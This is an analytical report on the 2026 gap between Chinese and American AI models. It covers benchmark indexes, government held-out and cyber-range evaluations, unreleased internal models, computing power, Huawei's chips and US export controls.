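Kimi K3's results from July 2026 are the best evidence for a much shorter lag. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines its own tests into an Intelligence Index, gave the model 57 points. That put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks with Elo scores, Kimi K3 scored 1,668, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,760 for Fable 5. By the Elo formula, Fable 5's work would beat Kimi K3's about 63% of the time, and Kimi K3's would beat Opus 4.8's about 60% of the time.

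When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Opus 4.8 was 49 days old and Fable 5 was 37. Because Kimi K3's score fell between theirs, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index. That result fits Fedasiuk's phrase "a matter of weeks".

But the same blogger, scaling01, got a very different answer with Epoch's index (ECI). Early results from Epoch and Moonshot led scaling01 to estimate a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. One reason is that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

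The two indexes reward different things. Scaling01 calculates that short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses software to complete a job, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI depends less on hand-picked weights, but it assumes that one underlying ability explains all the scores, which poorly describes a model that is excellent at office work and mediocre at maths. Scaling01's ECI estimate is also based on a handful of benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index is probably the better starting point for an employer choosing a model for ordinary office work, but the weak result in mathematics matters more for judging who could speed up scientific research with AI.

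The choice of index also affects forecasts. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

Developers have even more freedom when they publish their own results. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 covered images and agent tasks. None tested very long documents, cyber security, biology, chemistry or really demanding mathematics. A model that matches its rivals on the published benchmarks could be months behind in areas they don't cover. The selection doesn't make the good results false, however, and scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3's coding was comparable to the American frontier.

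Scaling01 also distinguishes two measures of lag. The usual one, the backward-looking lag, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be longer than the first if the leader has just made an unusually large jump. Scaling01 took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, as the American frontier and estimated that Chinese models would need about 11 months from its launch to match it. If that is right, Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about five months understated how far behind Chinese companies were.

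### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its American rivals

Moonshot's next model did better still. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and took fourth place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as the other leading Chinese models. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on individual tests:

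| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| BenchCAD, with tools | Three-dimensional design | 92.7% | 96.2% |
| BenchCAD, without tools | Three-dimensional design | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Questions about financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic work tasks | 1,846 (Elo) | 1,866 (Elo) |

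The 20-point difference on GDPval-AA means Opus 5.5 should win about 53% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on Terminal-Bench, well below both. Moonshot doesn't seem to have inflated its Terminal-Bench result, because Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 67%, slightly higher than Moonshot's figure.

The Terminal-Bench score calls for some caution, because Kimi K3 scored only 13% on the same test three months earlier, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*. The score alone can't show whether the extra post-training gave the model a broad new skill or prepared it well for this type of task. The article, though otherwise almost celebratory, adds that larger models such as Claude Fable often show more insight and write better in real use, even where the scores are close.

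Benchmark scores also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses to reach its answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. Needing more tokens for the same result is a disadvantage for a company that is short of chips.

Scores from different months are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, which was 11 points more than Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 must have dropped to 44 on the revised index. After a further revision, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported a score of 60 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, but for the same reason this doesn't show that it is stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The score is also a poor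 guide to its successor, GLM-5.4.

The gap at the top has changed just as fast. In October, Artificial Analysis calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones from 12 points to three. Within days, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead on version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change came from newer American models and some from the harder tests, but the totals don't separate the two effects. If the harder tests account for most of the change, the three-point gap in October was partly a product of saturation.

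EconoTimes also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model on another scale, the Progress Index, within 93 days. That is compatible with a deficit of 11 or 12 points, because a short lag can still mean a large score gap when the leading models improve quickly.

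## Government tests with withheld questions, and models that are not released

In a held-out test, the examiner keeps the questions private, so they are much less likely to end up in a model's training data. The US government's CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), use such tests alongside public ones to compare Chinese and American models. Their estimates of China's lag in 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months.

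### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI uses a simpler version of the item response theory behind Epoch's index. It leaves out the slope and gives each task, rather than each benchmark, its own difficulty. The chance that model *i*, with ability θ, completes task *j*, with difficulty δ, is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

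CAISI then rescales the ability scores to match Elo ratings, so a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten and a 200-point lead by about three.

CAISI gives each subject area equal weight, however many benchmarks it contains. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the one abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

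CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, about four months before DeepSeek made the model generally available. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and withheld the questions for two of the benchmarks. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. A model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The other was the "semi-private" set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

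| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | no result | 79% |
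| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 99% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10 to the power of 460/400, or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, its odds are one to one and GPT-5.5's are 14 to one, which means GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek completes one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about six times in ten. (The gaps in the table are smaller because most benchmarks mix in easy tasks that both models complete and hard ones that neither does.)

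In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 800 points, about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which implied a lag of about two months. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999 points, so on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time.

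PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond account for more than four-fifths of the total difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 across the benchmarks in the table. The widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The other two are the held-out tests, and DeepSeek's deficit on them could suggest that it had trained on the public questions. That would not explain the gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

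GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, the public software test, and only 41% on PortBench, almost the same as DeepSeek on both. The more likely explanation for the gap between the two tests seems to be that PortBench is harder, and therefore better at separating strong models from weaker ones, though both models may have seen the public questions.

The near-equal mathematics scores are also limited evidence of equal ability. All three benchmarks consist of advanced high-school problems and are nearly saturated. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, so one answer changes the score by nearly two percentage points. These tests can't show how DeepSeek compares with GPT-5.5 on research mathematics.

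### From DeepSeek-V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI first evaluated Chinese models in September 2025, when it compared three from DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best Chinese one, DeepSeek-V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the American model completed over 20% more tasks.

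Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on that. CAISI found it level with American models on knowledge and some mathematics. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But on Cybench, a set of security problems, it scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek-V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Chinese models do about as well as American ones on short questions with a definite answer, but much worse on long tasks in which a model has to use software, notice its mistakes and try again. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results showed the same pattern five months later.

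Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cyber security alone, it was about level with Opus 4.6, from February, which implies a lag of about four months.

China's measured lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but this may not mean that Chinese models improved. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 didn't cover abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's worst areas, and leaving out a weak subject can by itself shorten the measured lag. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

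Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench, and 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. The ranking of American models can also differ between public and private tests. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87% to 81% on SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it 61% to 78% on PortBench.

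### British and American tests of cyber security

AISI has concentrated on cyber security, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones, which in practice has mostly meant comparing Chinese models with American ones. It gives models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that need an expert. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

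AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Results on the ranges might reflect a weakness in long-term planning, though AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

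AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its release. The Last Ones, a cyber range, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on it on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

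The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On average, the American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Kimi K3 was only weeks behind, at least in cyber security. But the two institutes ran only a few tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

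Moonshot's model did much better in the most recent evaluation, from 8 December 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. On one called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi succeeded once on a harder version and Mythos 5 did not succeed at all.

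Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the figures support rough equality but don't show that Kimi is ahead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag is about four months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so by early December. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index in October, as Franzen reported. A buyer comparing the two models on that index would not see that GPT-6 Astra had completed a cyber security test that Kimi had not.

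None of the ranges had human defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. This limit applies equally to Chinese and American models, and it affects estimates of how dangerous the models are more than estimates of the gap between them.

### Objections to the government tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies doing well. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index shows it fairly steady.

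The two charts may differ because the Artificial Analysis index averages test scores, and gaps in those scores narrow as models approach the maximum. CAISI's scale has no maximum, so a gap on it can keep growing.

There is better evidence of political pressure over what CAISI may publish. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had stopped publishing its findings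 on censorship in Chinese models.

This kind of interference could make the series misleading if officials held back results they disliked, even though it wouldn't make the published scores wrong. Nobody outside the government knows whether they have done so.

CAISI has taken some precautions against bias. It chose all its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. (One of its charts does show only benchmarks on which DeepSeek trails, which makes DeepSeek look worse than the full results do.) CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. For example, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs.

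AISI's separate tests also found a lag of several months. They are useful corroboration, though Britain is a close American ally and AISI covers only cyber security.

Critics can also object that outsiders cannot check a secret test. If PortBench contained faulty tasks or favoured a programming style that American models happen to use, Z.ai and DeepSeek could not show it. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help even if the tasks stayed secret.

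The withheld questions may also be less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but it sends its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company has trained on those questions, though a Chinese critic could fairly ask what prevents them from doing so.

Withheld questions are nevertheless becoming more common. In July 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced a programme that will grade models in selected areas using data it doesn't make public, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

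The way testers run a model can also change its score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower, a difference larger than the gap between the leading models on those tests. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and probably underestimates them slightly.

CAISI checked its set-up by repeating tests whose results the developers had already published. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. These matches are good evidence that the models were running properly, but weaker evidence about PortBench and the cyber tests, where a model uses a separate program, called an agent scaffold, to run commands and read the results. CAISI gave every model the same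 standard scaffold, which is fair in one sense, but a model might do better with a scaffold designed for it.

Limits on tokens raise a similar problem. CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on PortBench, with output tokens counted in full and input tokens counted at a discount. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer will run out sooner, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses far more than most.

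An equal limit on spending would favour Chinese models. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, but do little if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Better set-ups and larger budgets would probably cut the measured lag by a month or two. They seem unlikely to eliminate it, given that GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and the two Chinese models scored 42% and 44%.

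### Which models count as the frontier

All these estimates depend on which American models the testers include. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models. Its tests of GLM-5.2 also included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview widened the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top American model on that test from 19 points to 36.

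CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Customers get versions that refuse or block more requests. Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos, and Martin reports that the US government ordered the company in June to withhold it from foreign nationals. A security company in Brazil may be choosing between Kimi K3.1 Pro and a weaker or more restricted American model. In that market, China is closer to the frontier than the tests suggest.

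American laboratories also have models that they haven't released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Unreleased models produced some of the year's biggest results in computer science. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found a much faster way to solve a famous logic problem, without human input. Another internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams' October paper, which overturned two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems.

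Unreleased models don't necessarily change the lag, because Chinese laboratories hold models back too. Suppose American laboratories release their models *h*<sub>US</sub> months after building them, and Chinese laboratories wait *h*<sub>CN</sub> months. Then

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

If China's public lag is six months and laboratories in both countries wait two months before releasing a model, the internal lag is also six months. If American laboratories wait five months and Chinese ones wait one, the internal lag is ten months. Public comparisons therefore understate China's lag when American laboratories wait longer, and overstate it when Chinese laboratories do.

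Nobody has published good figures for either delay. The American one may be growing, since Axios also reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do, Chinese models could catch up on every public test while falling further behind the unreleased American models. A company can still use an internal model to write code and help with research, so it gets much of the benefit without selling the model.

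The US government's CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five companies are American, so CAISI can usually judge a Chinese model only after its developer has released it.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and ByteDance's planned successor to Seed 2.1 Pro. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai need customers and investors, which gives them good reason to release models quickly. ByteDance can wait longer, and its flagship was more than five months old by December, so its internal models may be well ahead of its public one. But ByteDance's Zhu, who presumably knows what those models can do, saw a fairly large gap.

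## Computing power

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, a much wider gap than on most benchmarks. A laboratory's next model depends partly on the chips it can get. But Chinese laboratories have stayed within about four to eight months of American ones on most measures, so it isn't clear how much the shortage of chips holds them back.

Figures for computing power can count the chips inside a country, the chips its companies make, the chips they rent abroad, or the calculations that go into one model. China's disadvantage against the United States depends heavily on the measure. It is a little over two to one in data-centre capacity and about 25 to one in the output of each country's largest AI chip designer.

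### How many chips each country has

Analysts usually compare chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. A newer chip that does five times as many calculations per second counts as five H100-equivalents. The unit is based on a chip's theoretical speed and leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

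The latest figures for each country's share of AI computing power come mainly from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

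Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would put China's total at around two million and, at a 72 to 10 ratio of US to Chinese computing power, the US total at around 14 million. The amount smuggled is very uncertain and could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, which would put China's total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

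Both totals are already out of date. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the two countries had combined a year earlier. The ratio has probably changed less. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one in October. In November, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

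A count of the chips in a country doesn't show who uses them. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which count as Malaysian in customs data. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half the roughly two million that China had at home. The 2027 forecast dates from October, before the United States restricted such rentals.

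Some analysts count electrical capacity instead. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect American data centres to have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones just over 24. This measure makes China look much closer to the United States, partly because data centres also house ordinary servers and partly because Chinese AI chips need more electricity for the same work. Everlyn and colleagues also found that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

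Single sites are easier to check, since satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment. Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

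| What is counted | United States | China | Date and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | about 14 million H100-equivalents | about 2 million | End of 2025, including smuggled chips; calculated from Epoch's estimates |
| Share of computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | October 2026, including Chinese-made chips |
| Output of the largest chip designer | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | Epoch's estimate for 2026 |
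| Chips rented abroad | no estimate | about 1 million | 2026, foreign clouds only |
| A leading AI data centre | about 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | November 2026 |

### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. China has trouble making either the logic dies or the HBM.

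Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, to make their logic dies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC can't buy them. It has to print each layer in several passes on older machines, which Chan says leads to much lower yields and higher costs per chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch's figures, while the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

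Huawei has changed its designs to suit SMIC. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. Nvidia's B300 is, in theory, nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

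Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them will have slower memory that CXMT already makes in bulk. Another 430,000 will be older 910C chips that use leftover or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and 80,000 new chips will also depend on smuggled memory. Only 240,000, fewer than one in six, will have Chinese-made HBM. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, which will sell 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's will provide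 less than 4% as much total computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

Other Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips. Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026, according to Chan. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those were Huawei's. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Estimates of China's total production also differ. In January, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cited a think-tank report that implied Chinese companies would make fewer than 450,000 AI chips all year, less than a third of Epoch's later figure for Huawei alone.

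Even the higher figure falls short of Chinese demand. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because customers at home want more than it can make. China therefore can't offer other countries much of an alternative to Nvidia for now.

Huawei's future output depends heavily on foreign memory. Epoch calculates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11%. China's memory supply should grow quickly, but the slowness of Huawei's chips will then matter more. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents,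 less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei may be less far behind in practice. It links many more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does. Its next system connects up to 8,192 chips, while a standard Nvidia rack has 72, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Huawei's links get slower with distance. Some of the work of running a model also depends more on memory speed than on calculation. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Chinese laboratories also have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve its software.

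The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is still a serious weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips. China would also need more chips to match Nvidia's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculated that it might take 300,000 Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and spreading one job over three times as many chips is harder and uses more power.

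Chan is more optimistic about China's long-term prospects than Epoch's figures suggest. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their annual output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

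The United States also depends on chips made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, but the US government has some influence over where those chips go. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

### American export controls from 2022 to November 2026

During Donald Trump's first term, the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking tools went much further, because they applied to every Chinese buyer.

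Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just inside the limits. The H800 calculated about as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In October 2023 the US government tightened the rules to cover the H800, and Nvidia produced the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory and runs trained models well. In December 2024 the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

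In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of unsold stock. A few months later the administration agreed to license the chip in return for a share of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

The H200 was a bigger concession. It is the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, and IFP, a Washington think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips of that generation. Ostrovsky reported that Chinese companies could get up to 890,000 H200s under a January 2026 rule. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 890,000 of them would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found that three million H200s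 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200 chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry, told Ostrovsky that Beijing had reasons to appear to refuse them, because it wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips and persuade Washington that China didn't need American ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that China can do without American chips. The American share of new computing power rose in early 2026, which suggests that H200s did not reach China in large numbers in those months.

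Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling that renting chips abroad remained generally legal for Chinese companies. *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. On 19 November 2026 a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences where overseas data centres use advanced American chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the department grants.

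Moonshot may suffer badly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with the company who say that it usually leaves about six months between major releases. They expect the interval to stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses its overseas computing power entirely. (Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, partly for other reasons.)

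Suppose Moonshot is five months behind the frontier when it releases a model. With six months between releases, it is 11 months behind just before the next one and eight months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average rises to 11 months. This assumes that each new model still gets within five months of the frontier, which would be harder with fewer chips. But China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

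Moonshot, the company behind China's best-performing models in 2026, apparently expects to develop new models half as fast without chips that the United States controls. The sources are anonymous and describe a worst case, so the delay may not happen, but their account is some of the most direct evidence available on China's independence.

The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Departing Chinese customers might be part of the reason, though a one-month fall could have other causes.

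### Does less computing power mean a longer lag?

More computing power and better algorithms both help a laboratory train better models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory could match last year's result with about a sixth of the computing power. If Chinese and American laboratories share these gains, a laboratory with fewer chips can reach the same result later.

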